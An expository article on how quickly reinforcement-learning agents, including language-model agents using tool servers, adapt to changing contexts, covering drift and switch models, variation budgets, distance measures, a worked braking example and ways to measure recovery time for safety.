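# How Fast Agents Adapt When Their Context Changes, and What Follows for Safety

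## Agents, contexts and the two speeds

Adaptation speed is how quickly an artificial agent can adjust its behaviour to suit new conditions. An agent is any system that observes its surroundings, chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. Examples include the controller of a car, a program that recommends films and a language model that operates a computer. Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns what to do from the rewards that follow its actions. Much of that theory assumes that the surroundings follow fixed rules, but roads get wet and traffic thickens. Behaviour that was safe under the old conditions can be dangerous under the new ones until the agent adapts.

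Whether an agent catches up in time depends on two speeds. The required adaptation speed is how fast the agent's behaviour must change for it to stay safe, and it rises as the context changes faster. The achievable adaptation speed is the fastest change the agent can follow while staying within its safety limit. The feasibility ratio is the required speed divided by the achievable speed, and when it is above 1, the agent will probably fall behind.

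### States, actions and a hidden context

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and the reward function r(s, a) gives the reward for taking that action in that state. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent chooses actions by a rule called its policy, and learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

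This model does not distinguish a poor result from a disaster. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a safety cost, a number that measures how harmful or risky an action is. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) starts from the constrained MDP, in which the agent must maximise reward while keeping its expected total cost below a threshold. This constraint is fairly weak, since a policy can satisfy it on average and still do all its harm in a few moments. A stricter constraint applies at every time step, and any step at which the agent breaks it is a violation.

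*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) formalizes context, using the example of a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location or device, which the site may not be able to see. A contextual MDP consists of a set of contexts and a function that assigns an ordinary MDP to each, all with the same states and actions. The context is hidden and stays fixed for an episode, which is one complete run of interaction. Hallak and colleagues note that the agent loses some reward in every new episode before it identifies the context, so its total loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of episodes, however good its models have become.

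Later work let the context change over time. In *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022), the next context depends on the current one and may begin in the middle of an episode. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, includes a safety cost, so the context κ determines the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, κ), the reward r(s, a, κ) and the safety cost c(s, a, κ). Below, "context" always means the conditions, often hidden from the agent, that determine how its actions lead to outcomes, rewards and harms. (People who work on language models also use the word for the text available to a model.) An environment whose context changes over time is nonstationary.

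A changing environment can also be described as one whose physics never changes but whose state the agent only partly sees. Khetarpal and colleagues accept this description as equally valid and show how to convert one into the other. Treating time as an unobserved part of the state turns the changing rules into fixed ones. The choice matters little for safety, because on either description the agent has to infer the hidden part from evidence that takes time to arrive.

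### How a context can change

A drift is a gradual change of context and a switch is a sudden one. Khetarpal and colleagues give both a mathematical form. Under drift, the difference between the rules at times t and t′ stays below C·|t − t′| for some constant C, which puts a ceiling on the rate of change. Under switching, the rules stay constant for a while and then jump. A ceiling on the rate is worth a lot to a slow agent, because it also limits how wrong the agent can be after a given delay. A switch comes with no such limit. (Some theorists instead cap the sum of all changes over a period, the variation budget, which leaves room for both.)

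Changes also differ in how much the agent is told about them. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for testing agents in changing simulated environments. In its frozen lake example, an agent crossing the ice moves in its intended direction with some probability, which falls when the lake becomes more slippery. The toolkit can give the agent no notice, notify it only that something has changed, or also report the size of the change. The user can also choose between a single change and a series.

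Keplinger and colleagues point out that an agent may lack the time to train a new policy even when it knows exactly how slippery the lake has become. *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* (2024) addresses the period between when an agent detects a change and when it has learned a new, nearly optimal policy.

Changes also differ in their cause. Khetarpal and colleagues call change passive if it happens regardless of what the agent does, active if it depends on the agent's actions, and hybrid if it is a mixture of the two. Rain on a road is passive. Active change is common where there are other learners, because if they adjust to the agent, its own actions keep changing the rules it faces. An agent that causes the change can sometimes do less so that it doesn't need to adapt as fast. It can't do this with the weather, so it can only forecast, keep a larger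 margin or learn faster.

### Recovering eventually and recovering in time

An agent that always adapts eventually can still be unsafe, because safety depends on whether it recovers in time. Tomashevskiy's survey contains two requirements on adaptation. The first is that, as time goes to infinity, the gap between the best possible performance and the agent's performance after a change must shrink to a tolerable size. An agent can meet this requirement whether it takes a second or a year to adapt. The second requirement puts an upper bound on the adjustment time itself. Tomashevskiy proposes treating that bound as a constraint alongside the ordinary safety constraints, because a vehicle whose control system takes too long to adjust to unfamiliar conditions can crash.

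*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a learned controller for a small-scale car that needed around 40,000 steps to adapt from the simulator to the real car, and about 10,000 to adapt to an isolated change in the real car's dynamics. According to the paper, there is no fundamental obstacle to adapting to any change, "given enough time". That may well be right, but if such a car acted ten times a second (an assumed figure), 10,000 steps would take almost 17 minutes. That is fast enough to adapt to tyre wear over months, but far too slow for a patch of ice.

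An agent can adapt too late in two ways. As Tomashevskiy argues in the paper on adaptive safety constraints, it may keep satisfying a constraint that no longer fits. For example, after snow has fallen, it may still follow a speed limit chosen in dry test conditions. Or the agent may already have the right constraint but too little time left to put it into effect.

### Why the clock must be a real one

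Researchers often count time in episodes or training steps. This is convenient, but it hides the fact that an environment can change while the agent is training. If the environment changes only when the agent begins a new episode, the agent controls when changes happen and can train for as long as it likes between them. In *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Ding and colleagues (2023) objected that real environments change in wall-clock time, which passes whatever the agent is doing.

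Their example is a robot that has to reach a moving target box. It has ten seconds, and one update of its policy takes one second. On the usual assumption, that the box moves once per episode, more updates between episodes are always better, because the box will be in the same place however long the training takes. Once the box moves by the clock, the robot has to choose:

| | Ten interactions | Four interactions |
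|---|---|---|
| Times of interaction | every second, 1 to 10 | seconds 1, 4, 7 and 10 |
| Training after each | 1 second | 3 seconds |
| Forecast of the box's position | good, from plenty of data | less accurate, from few data |
| Policy for reaching the forecast position | may be far from optimal | nearly optimal |

With ten interactions, the robot has a good idea of where the box will be but may be bad at getting there. With only four, it gets better at reaching its target, but the box may have moved by then. More training improves the policy while the information it is based on becomes outdated. The best schedule therefore lies somewhere in between and depends on how fast the box moves, a trade-off that an episode count cannot express.

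The point has become more pressing with language-model agents, which reason at length before they act. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) put such agents into three simple games that advanced at a fixed rate whether or not the model had finished thinking. They measured time in tokens, the fragments of text a model generates one after another. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when the game allowed 32,000 tokens per move, but 0.05 when it allowed 4,000, partly because the agent carried out plans made for a position that had since changed.

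Training is part of the cause. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, observe that developers train these agents on tasks such as coding and mathematics, where nothing moves until the agent acts. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on versions of Frogger and Snake that also paused until it acted, then tested it on versions that kept moving while it reasoned. At the highest time pressure, it lost at least 97% of its reward on every task. In both studies, the pieces move while the model reasons, but the rules of the game stay the same. If the context changed too, the agent would need additional time to notice the change and learn the new rules.

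### Where the framing comes from

Lee and colleagues introduced the two speeds in 2023, calling them tempos. Environment tempo is how fast the environment changes, and agent tempo is how often the agent updates its policy. Their method sets the training time by balancing the two.

Agent tempo is only a rough proxy for adaptation speed, because frequent updates may not lead to quick recovery. A year later, some of the same researchers found that agents that paused updating for part of the time earned more reward in three test environments than agents that updated continually (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2024, *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*). An agent that cannot tell when a change will come may adapt too early as well as too late.

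Both of these papers are about lost reward. Tomashevskiy applied the idea to safety in 2026, first with the survey's proposed bound on adjustment time and then in two papers that make adaptation speed a safety constraint. The paper on adaptive safety constraints compares the speed that safe adaptation requires with an estimate of the speed the agent can reach, and restricts the agent's actions when the estimate falls short. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) builds its method on that comparison, with "adjustment speed" meaning adaptation speed. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) turns forecasts of the context into safety constraints in advance. This safety work is new, and its evidence comes from a narrow domain, since all three papers test their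 methods in simulated driving.

### A constructed example: braking on a road that grows slippery

The following example is invented, and it is simple enough to check by hand. A robot drives at 10 m/s behind another vehicle that might stop dead at any moment. To come to a halt the robot needs

d = v² / (2μg)

metres, where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. The friction is the context. University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Static and Kinetic Friction* gives approximate values of 0.80 for a tyre sliding on concrete and 0.40 on a wet road; HyperPhysics' *Friction and Automobile Tires* has about 0.7 for dry roads. At μ = 0.8 the robot needs 6.4 m, and at μ = 0.4 it needs 12.7 m.

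The robot cannot observe μ, so it computes a stopping distance from an estimate and keeps a gap 1.25 times as long. Because stopping distance is inversely proportional to friction, the gap is long enough exactly when the estimate is at most 1.25 times the true μ. A gap shorter than the robot's true stopping distance counts as a violation, even if the vehicle ahead never brakes.

Now let rain set in, so that μ falls by 0.02 per second. If the estimate trails the truth by some number of seconds (the lag), it is too high by 0.02 times that number. Dividing the tolerated error by 0.02 gives the longest lag the robot can afford:

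| True μ | Stopping distance | Tolerated error in the estimate | Tolerated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6.4 m | 0.20 | 10 s |
| 0.64 | 8.0 m | 0.16 | 8 s |
| 0.48 | 10.6 m | 0.12 | 6 s |
| 0.40 | 12.7 m | 0.10 | 5 s |

The rain falls at a steady rate, but the robot has to respond twice as quickly at the end as at the start. This is because its safety margin is a fixed percentage of the friction, so the margin shrinks as the friction falls.

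Suppose that the robot's lag is 6 seconds, and that μ falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over 20 seconds and stays there. The gap is long enough for the first 16 seconds, but becomes too short when μ drops below 0.48. The shortfall is greatest at 20 seconds, when the estimate is 0.52 and the robot keeps a gap of 12.3 m but needs 12.7 m. At 21 seconds the estimate reaches 0.50 and the gap is sufficient again, and by 26 seconds the estimate is correct. Although the robot always adapts completely, for five seconds it could not have stopped before hitting the vehicle ahead.

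The example simplifies by assuming that the brakes work instantly, that the gap widens as soon as the estimate changes, and that friction stays constant during braking. The last assumption is a little optimistic, because stopping from 10 m/s at μ = 0.4 takes about 2.5 s, during which steady rain would lower μ by another 0.05.

A switch would be much worse for the same robot. If μ fell instantly from 0.8 to 0.4, the robot would need 12.7 m but, because of its 6 s lag, would keep only 8.0 m for the next six seconds. Any lag above zero would leave it with too little distance for some time.

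## Measuring how fast the context changes

Measuring how fast the context changes requires choosing what to track, which distance to use, what interval to compare over, and how to estimate the rate from noisy data. These choices can affect the result so much that two careful people watching the same road for the same twenty seconds can report rates that differ several times over. Much of the vocabulary comes from the study of concept drift, the machine-learning term for change over time in the distribution that data come from.

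### Counting switches

The simplest measure is how often the context switches or, equivalently, the mean time between switches. When Tomashevskiy tested adjustment speed as a safety constraint in simulated traffic, the context stayed the same from one time step to the next with probability 0.5, so each context lasted 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 steps on average. An agent that needs ten steps of data to recognise a context cannot keep up with switches this frequent, even if it has learned to drive well in each context.

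Counting context changes ignores their size, so a damp patch and a sheet of ice each count as one change. It also requires clear boundaries between one context and the next, which many series lack. In *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments*, Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2024) ran a change-point detector, a program that identifies when the statistics of a series shift, on a context that varied smoothly. When they made the detector slightly more sensitive, it reported 34 change points, although the series had no distinct segments. They prefer to check whether two context values differ by more than a threshold, |zᵢ − zⱼ| > τ, which works on any series. This check requires a context the agent can observe, as it could in their experiments, and someone still has to choose τ.

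The line between a switch and a drift depends on a chosen threshold. In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) call a period stable if the distribution stays the same for at least a time φ, and a drift abrupt if it takes at most a time δ. They leave φ open because suitable values differ between domains. For safety, a sensible value for δ is the agent's own lag, because a change that finishes before the agent can respond is a switch for that agent, even if an instrument could record every stage.

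### Net change, path length and rate

When the context is a known physical quantity, the best measure to start with is its change per second. In the braking example, rain lowers the friction μ by 0.02 per second, which anyone with the right instrument can check. But this measure covers only the quantity someone thought to measure. Worn brakes or a steeper hill would also lengthen the robot's stopping distance without changing μ. There is also no obvious way to add a loss of friction to a change in gradient.

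Webb and colleagues get around this by comparing whole probability distributions. They write D(t, u) for the distance between the distribution of the data at time t and the distribution at time u, and build the other measures from it. The last two columns below apply them to the braking example, with the plain difference in μ as the distance:

| Measure | Formula | μ falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in 20 s | μ falls to 0.4 in 10 s, then returns to 0.8 in 10 s |
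|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | D(t, u) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Path length | sum of D over ever shorter steps from t to u | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average rate | path length / (u − t) | 0.02 per s | 0.04 per s |

The magnitude of the round trip is zero because the road is the same before and after the shower, even though the robot had to adapt twice. Path length counts both changes but doesn't show when they happened. Webb and colleagues also define a rate at a single moment, the limit of n·D(t − 0.5/n, t + 0.5/n) as n grows. At a switch this limit has no finite value, because the difference stays at 0.4 however short the interval becomes.

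### Variation budgets

Reinforcement learning theory mostly uses the variation budget, which adds up all the changes over a period. Ding, Jin and Lavaei (2022), in *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, define one budget for rewards and one for transitions. With m counting episodes and h counting the steps within an episode, they are

Bᵣ = Σₘ Σₕ maxₛ,ₐ |rₕᵐ(s, a) − rₕᵐ⁺¹(s, a)|

Bₚ = Σₘ Σₕ maxₛ,ₐ ‖Pₕᵐ(· | s, a) − Pₕᵐ⁺¹(· | s, a)‖₁

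The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, which is 0 when the sets are identical and 2 when they have no outcome in common. The budget is the sum, over all steps, of the largest change in the rules for any state and action since the last episode. It is still regularly used, for example in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), partly because theorists can state bounds on lost reward in terms of it.

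Budgets from different papers are not always comparable. If the transitions at every step shift by 0.8 between two episodes of 100 steps, the change counts as 80 under Ding and colleagues' definition, which sums over steps, but as 0.8 under Lee and colleagues' definition, which does not.

The bigger problem for safety is that a total doesn't show how the change is spread over time. For example, suppose an action's probability of success falls from 0.9 to 0.5 over 100 steps in two environments, all at once at step 50 in one and by 0.004 at every step in the other. Rewards stay the same. In each environment, the agent's estimate of the probability lags the true value by ten steps, and the agent is safe as long as the estimate is off by no more than 0.1.

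| | Single switch | Steady drift |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 1 | 100 |
| Size of each change in the transitions | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.004 + 0.004 = 0.008 |
| Variation budget | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average rate per step | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Sum of the agent's errors until it catches up | 4 | 4 |
| Largest error | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Steps with an error above 0.1 | 10 | 0 |

The two agents accumulate the same total error, which helps to explain why the budget suits a theory of total lost reward. But only the agent facing the switch is ever unsafe, for ten steps. It therefore helps to report the budget together with the largest change within any period as long as the agent's lag, which is 0.8 for the switch and 0.08 for the drift.

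The budget also uses the largest change over all states and actions, including those the agent never encounters. A side road that the robot never uses could ice over and account for the whole budget. Averaging over the states the robot visits would correct this, but it could hide a rare state in which the change is dangerous.

### Choosing a distance

The distance in the variation budget measures how much probability has moved but not how far. Suppose the robot's stopping distance is always 6.4 m and then changes to always being 6.5 m. The two distributions have no outcome in common, so the distance between them is 2, the maximum. It would also be 2 if the stopping distance had grown to 12.7 m. The Wasserstein distance is, roughly, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.1 m for the change to 6.5 m and 6.3 m for the change to 12.7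 m.

Srikanth and Aggarwal (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Predictive Flow Matching Under Distribution Drift*, study generative models that a developer must deploy before any data from the current conditions arrive. They measure drift as a sum of Wasserstein distances and can estimate this sum from samples, without reference to any particular model.

Webb and colleagues prefer a distance that is the same in both directions and satisfies the triangle inequality, which means the direct distance between two distributions is never longer than the route through a third. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice, has neither property. It can also be infinite when the new context produces an outcome that was impossible in the old one, a change that a safety engineer would want to measure. In their case study, they use the Hellinger distance, which has both properties and is always finite.

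### Weighting change by its effect on safety

All of these distances measure how much the world has changed, but safety depends on how much more dangerous it has become. A similar problem arises when measuring changes in reward. *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2021) studies problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of K options and sees only the reward of the one it picked. Suk and Kpotufe point out that the total variation can grow in proportion to the number of rounds even when the best option never changes and the agent therefore has nothing to relearn.

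The count therefore includes only significant shifts. A shift is significant once every option has done badly over some stretch of rounds. An option has done badly over n rounds if its total shortfall against the best option in each round is at least √(K·n), where K is the number of options. If a new option becomes best by a margin of δ but the old one regains its place within about 1/δ² rounds, the change does not count. For a margin of 0.1, that is about 100 rounds.

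*Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) also measures a change by its consequences, in this case how much it alters the expected total reward of an action. Srikanth and Aggarwal have a second measure, which ignores any change that affects every candidate model's error equally.

These weightings can mislead about safety. A brief change reduces reward only slightly, but three seconds of ice are enough for a collision. And if ice makes every available action more dangerous by the same amount, the risk rises without changing the ranking of the actions.

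For safety, the natural weight is the response of the safety cost c to the context κ:

rate of change of the cost = |∂c/∂κ| × |dκ/dt|

In the braking example, the stopping distance can serve as the cost. It responds to friction at v²/(2gμ²) metres per unit of μ. The same rain, at the same 0.02 per second, therefore lengthens the stopping distance by 0.16 m per second when μ is 0.8 and by 0.64 m per second when μ is 0.4. At 20 m/s instead of 10, the second figure would be 2.5 m per second, and for a parked robot it would be zero. (The tolerated lag only halves between μ = 0.8 and μ = 0.4, because the robot's margin in metres doubles.)

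The direction of the change also matters. A symmetric distance gives the same value whether μ rises from 0.4 to 0.8 or falls from 0.8 to 0.4, but a robot that failed to adapt to the rise would only keep a longer gap than it needed. A measure for safety should count only changes that make the agent's current behavior riskier. But this requires a model of how the risk depends on the context, and such a model is least reliable in contexts the agent has not met before.

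Many small changes to software matter for safety. Language-model agents often reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server publishes each tool with a description and a schema, a formal list of the inputs it accepts. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compared successive releases of 39 tool servers, 604 releases in all, and found 1,197 schema changes. In 580 of these, every old call remained valid, so the usual compatibility test would not flag them. But at least 76 of the 580 added or widened an input that affects what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. In one case, a tool for executing commands gained an input that selects the command interpreter, so a safety rule written for one interpreter no longer determined what the agent could run.

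### Distances in a learned context space

When nobody knows exactly what the context consists of, a neural network can learn a representation of it. Tomashevskiy trains an encoder that turns a window of recent states and actions into a list of numbers, κ̂, which helps to predict the next state. The measure of change is the straight-line distance between the present κ̂ and a forecast of it ten updates ahead:

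A = ‖κ̂(t + Δ) − κ̂(t)‖₂

A single number can then cover changes in traffic density, in the speed and aggressiveness of other drivers, and in sensor noise, but it has no meaning outside the network. Multiplying the encoder's outputs by ten and dividing the weights applied to them by ten leaves the predictions unchanged but makes A ten times as large. Tomashevskiy expresses the agent's capacity to adapt in the same units, so that dividing A by the capacity cancels the scale. This works only if the capacity is recalibrated every time the encoder changes.

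Retraining can change more than the scale of the encoder's output. Suppose one training run produces an encoder that outputs μ, and another produces one that outputs 1/μ. With suitable decoders, both predict equally well.

| Change in friction | Distance if the output is μ | Distance if the output is 1/μ | Increase in stopping distance at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.9 m |
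| 0.4 to 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 4.2 m |

The two changes are equal in μ, but in 1/μ one is almost five times the other. No single factor converts one column into the other, so a threshold chosen for one encoder may be wrong for its replacement even after rescaling.

Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, demonstrate the problem with data on gene activity. Models trained from scratch on the same data produced similar clusters, but the straight-line distances between the clusters changed significantly from one run to the next. They instead measure distance through the decoder, the part of the model that turns the representation back into data. They decode the paths between two points and take the length of the shortest decoded path. They prove that this distance is the same for any two models that produce the same distribution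 of data, under mild conditions on the decoder, chiefly that it is smooth and never maps two points to the same output.

The last column of the table is a small example of much the same approach, because the change in metres does not depend on the robot's encoder. The proof covers generative models rather than agents, but the approach could probably be extended to agents, because an encoder trained to predict the next state comes with a predictor that plays a similar role to the decoder.

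### Choosing the interval

Lee and colleagues make the interval part of the definition. Their time-elapsing variation budget compares the environment at wall-clock times t₁, t₂ and so on, separated by the agent's training time Δ:

Bₚ(Δ) = Σₖ maxₛ,ₐ ‖P(· | s, a) at time tₖ₊₁ − P(· | s, a) at time tₖ‖₁

Rewards have a matching budget, Bᵣ(Δ). Both budgets depend on Δ, so an agent that trains for longer between interactions can have a different budget in the same environment. Lee and colleagues limit the difference by assuming that B(cΔ) ≤ c^α·B(Δ) for some c above 1. The exponents α, one for transitions and one for rewards, are called the drifting constants. For a steady drift in one direction, α can be 0, because the changes add up to the same total however the period is divided.

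Changes that reverse are harder to handle. Suppose that the robot crosses alternating strips of dry and wet road, so that μ is 0.8 at every even second and 0.4 at every odd one. Over 12 seconds, the total change in μ depends on how often the robot looks:

| Time between readings | Changes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 12 changes of 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 2 s | none | 0 |
| 3 s | 4 changes of 0.4 | 1.6 |

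A robot that takes a reading every two seconds measures no change in the road. If it lengthens the interval to three seconds, the total change it measures rises from 0 to 1.6, and no finite α satisfies the inequality for that increase in the interval.

The choice of interval can even determine whether a drift appears to reverse or continue. *When Can You Correct Distribution Drift in Temporal Graph Generation?* (2026), a study of models that generate networks that change over time, divides the same data into 10 to 50 successive windows. With 10 windows, the correlation between one change and the next was between −0.55 and −0.45 in all five test conditions, so successive changes tended to go in opposite directions. With 50 windows, the correlation was between 0.15 and 0.22, so changes tended to continue in the same direction. A forecaster who saw only one of these results would draw the wrong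 conclusion about the other time scale.

Very short intervals also cause problems. *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017) explains that a reliable estimate of a distribution requires a large sample, which is usually impossible to get for a single instant, so one has to compare longer periods. But for safety, the interval should be no longer than the agent can safely lag behind a change. Otherwise a dangerous change can begin and end without appearing in the data.

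### Estimating the rate from data

The braking robot shows how tight that limit can be. Suppose that it gets one friction reading per second, each with an independent random error of standard deviation σ = 0.05. It fits a straight line to the last n readings and takes the slope as the rate of change. The standard error of the slope, which is the typical size of the mistake in it, is

σ × √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

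| Readings | Time from first to last | Standard error of the slope | True slope (0.02) divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 s | 0.016 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 6 s | 0.0094 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 9 s | 0.0055 | 3.6 |

Five readings barely distinguish the rain from no change. Ten give a usable estimate but take 9 seconds, and the longest safe lag is 8 seconds when μ is 0.64 and 5 seconds when μ is 0.4. By the time the robot has estimated how fast the road is getting worse, it may already be too close to the vehicle ahead. Taking ten readings per second would bring the standard error down to 0.0049 within five seconds if their errors were independent, but readings a tenth of a second apart often share the same error.

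Adding up the raw changes, as the formula for path length suggests, works even worse. The noise alone gives the difference between two successive readings a standard deviation of 0.07. If the errors are normally distributed, the average absolute difference on an unchanging road is 0.056 per second, which adds up to a path length of 1.13 over 20 seconds. With the rain it would be 1.17. The true path lengths are 0 and 0.4, so a budget estimated this way mostly reflects sensor noise.

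An error of 0.05 is also optimistic. In *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, Ojala (2026) notes that a vehicle can generally observe the available friction only at the limits of its tyres' grip. In a simulation with deliberately aggressive driving, the best standard method for estimating friction during the drive had a root-mean-square error of 0.131. A new method that processed the recording afterwards reduced the error to 0.087. Its estimates come too late for the vehicle that made the recording, but they could warn others.

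With an error of 0.131, the robot would need 19 readings to match the precision of ten readings with an error of 0.05, even if the larger error behaved like independent noise, which is a generous assumption. Taking 19 readings would use almost all of the 20 seconds over which friction falls. Ojala expects accuracy to be lower in ordinary driving, since gentler manoeuvres reveal less about grip. A robot that drives more gently may therefore take longer to detect that the road has become slippery.

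When the true rate of change cannot be measured, one can plan with a deliberately high estimate. *Tracking Drift* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adjusts how much an agent explores according to how fast the best policy is drifting. The agent usually cannot observe that drift, so the method substitutes a signal based by default on the agent's own prediction errors. The signal only has to be at least as large as the true drift. It can overestimate the drift, because prediction errors also rise when an agent visits unfamiliar states in an unchanged environment.

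For the braking robot, a simple high estimate is the measured slope plus two standard errors. If the measured slope after five readings is exactly 0.02, the robot plans for 0.052 per second, and the lag it can tolerate at μ = 0.8 falls from 10 seconds to less than 4.

### Rates of change in the field

Part of a language-model agent's context is the set of tools it can call, and researchers have begun to measure how fast that set changes. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,869 repositories with remotely hosted tool servers and tested the servers every week for three months. The share of servers that were valid fell from 72.7% in week 1 to 52.0% in week 12. A steady loss of 3% of the remaining valid servers each week would produce this decline.

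The effect on an agent depends on how many servers it relies on. Tasks in Liu and colleagues' benchmark use 3.76 servers on average. If each server independently had a 3% chance of failing each week, an agent that needed four of them would lose at least one in about 11% of weeks.

Liu and colleagues also traced 9,273 versions of 515 servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and deprecated another 22.1%, for a total of 54.6%. These figures compare the start of each history with its end, so they don't measure how quickly the tools changed or how often a tool changed in between.

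Averages can also hide large differences between servers. In Ameur and colleagues' sample, the official reference servers had 87 schema changes across 337 pairs of successive releases, or about one for every four pairs. Popular third-party servers had 1,110 across 228 pairs, or almost five per pair.

Version histories miss some changes, so an agent that watches only for new releases will miss them too. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) probed the tools of 16 published servers eleven times over eleven weeks while keeping the version numbers fixed. Seven of the 59 tools gave responses that differed from their recorded ones, three of them after the same version was reinstalled.

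Android apps provide a longer record. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark for malware detection, compares the features of apps from each year with those from 2013. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which runs from 0 to 1. For features based on the structure of an app's function calls, the statistic rose from 0.0006 in the 2013 baseline to 0.1405 in 2025, an average of about 0.012 per year. Because every comparison is with 2013, this rate is a net figure, and the features may have changed faster from one year to the next.

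## Measuring how fast an agent adapts

An agent's design and its average reward are poor guides to how fast it adapts, so its speed has to come from a test. The basic test has four steps:

1. Keep the agent in one context until its reward and its violation rate are stable.
2. Change the context by a known amount and start a clock.
3. Record reward and violations against the time since the change, until both are stable again or a time limit runs out.
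4. Repeat with changes of other sizes and kinds, often enough to estimate how frequently the agent recovers from each.

In a simulator, researchers set the new value directly. With real robots, they change something they can measure. In *Learning on the Fly*, Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025) attached a stand to a small drone, which raised its mass from 190 to 260 g, and then aimed a fan at it.

Adaptation time should be measured from when the context changes, not from when the agent detects the change, because slow detection delays adaptation. It should also include the agent's computing time, measured on the hardware it will use in deployment. Pan and colleagues' drone got its commands from a workstation with a powerful graphics card and its position from a motion-capture system. The same software would probably take longer on a drone's own computer.

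In simulated traffic, Tomashevskiy logged the context, the switches and the violations at every step, which is the right data to record. Two of the measures were the violation rate over the first 1,000 steps after a switch and the rate between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after it. But in the main experiment the context lasted only two steps on average, so about 500 more switches occurred within those first 1,000 steps. The two rates would therefore be much the same whether the agent recovered from each switch quickly, slowly or not at all. For an agent with no safety mechanism, they were 0.0690 and 0.0698. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the measures do not describe recovery from an isolated switch.

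If the agent learns during operation, each test also trains it, so by its tenth test on a slippery road it has already practiced nine times. Running each test on a fresh copy of the agent avoids this. The two directions of a change, such as a road getting wet and drying out, also need separate tests.

### Four measures of recovery

Four numbers summarise the record of a test. Below, R₀ is the average reward before the change, rₜ is the reward at time t after it, and vₜ is 1 if a violation occurs at time t and 0 otherwise.

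- Recovery time is the time from the change until the violation rate is back within its limit and stays there.
- Time to 90% is the time from the change until the average reward is back to at least 0.9·R₀ and stays there.
- Total loss is the sum of R₀ − rₜ over the recovery period.
- Peak violation rate is the highest average of vₜ over any W consecutive steps.

The words "stays there" matter because violations often come in bursts, as they did in Tomashevskiy's simulations, and a quiet stretch between two bursts can look like a recovery.

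The braking robot from the constructed example, with its lag of 6 seconds, shows how much depends on the details. The table compares the sudden fall in friction from 0.8 to 0.4 with the same fall spread over 20 seconds:

| Measure | Switch | Drift over 20 s |
|---|---|---|
| Period in which the gap is too short | 0 to 6 s | 16 to 21 s |
| Recovery time from the start of the change | 6 s | 21 s |
| Recovery time from the end of the change | 6 s | 1 s |
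| Largest shortfall in the gap | about 5 m | about 0.5 m |
| Peak violation rate, 10 s window | 60% | 50% |
| Peak violation rate, 1,000 s window | 0.6% | 0.5% |

For the drift, a recovery time of 21 seconds makes the robot look slow even though it was safe for the first 16, while a recovery time of 1 second makes it look quick despite the five seconds it spent in danger. A tester who uses drifts should therefore say when the clock started and also report the time spent in violation. The window for the peak rate should be chosen with the same care, because a window as long as the 1,000 steps Tomashevskiy uses would almost hide a burst of six.

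Time to 90% doesn't work as a measure when the new context doesn't allow 90% of the old reward. A robot on a wet road has to drive more slowly or keep a longer gap, however well it has adapted. Researchers can instead train a second agent in the new context for as long as it takes and use its reward as the reference. The percentage also makes sense only if zero reward means something. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, a drone that should have hovered in place was off by 0.015 m on average with no disturbance. Under a large disturbance, the error was 1.228 m without adaptation and 0.105 m with it. Readers need both comparisons, because adaptation removed 91% of the error but still left it seven times as large as with no disturbance.

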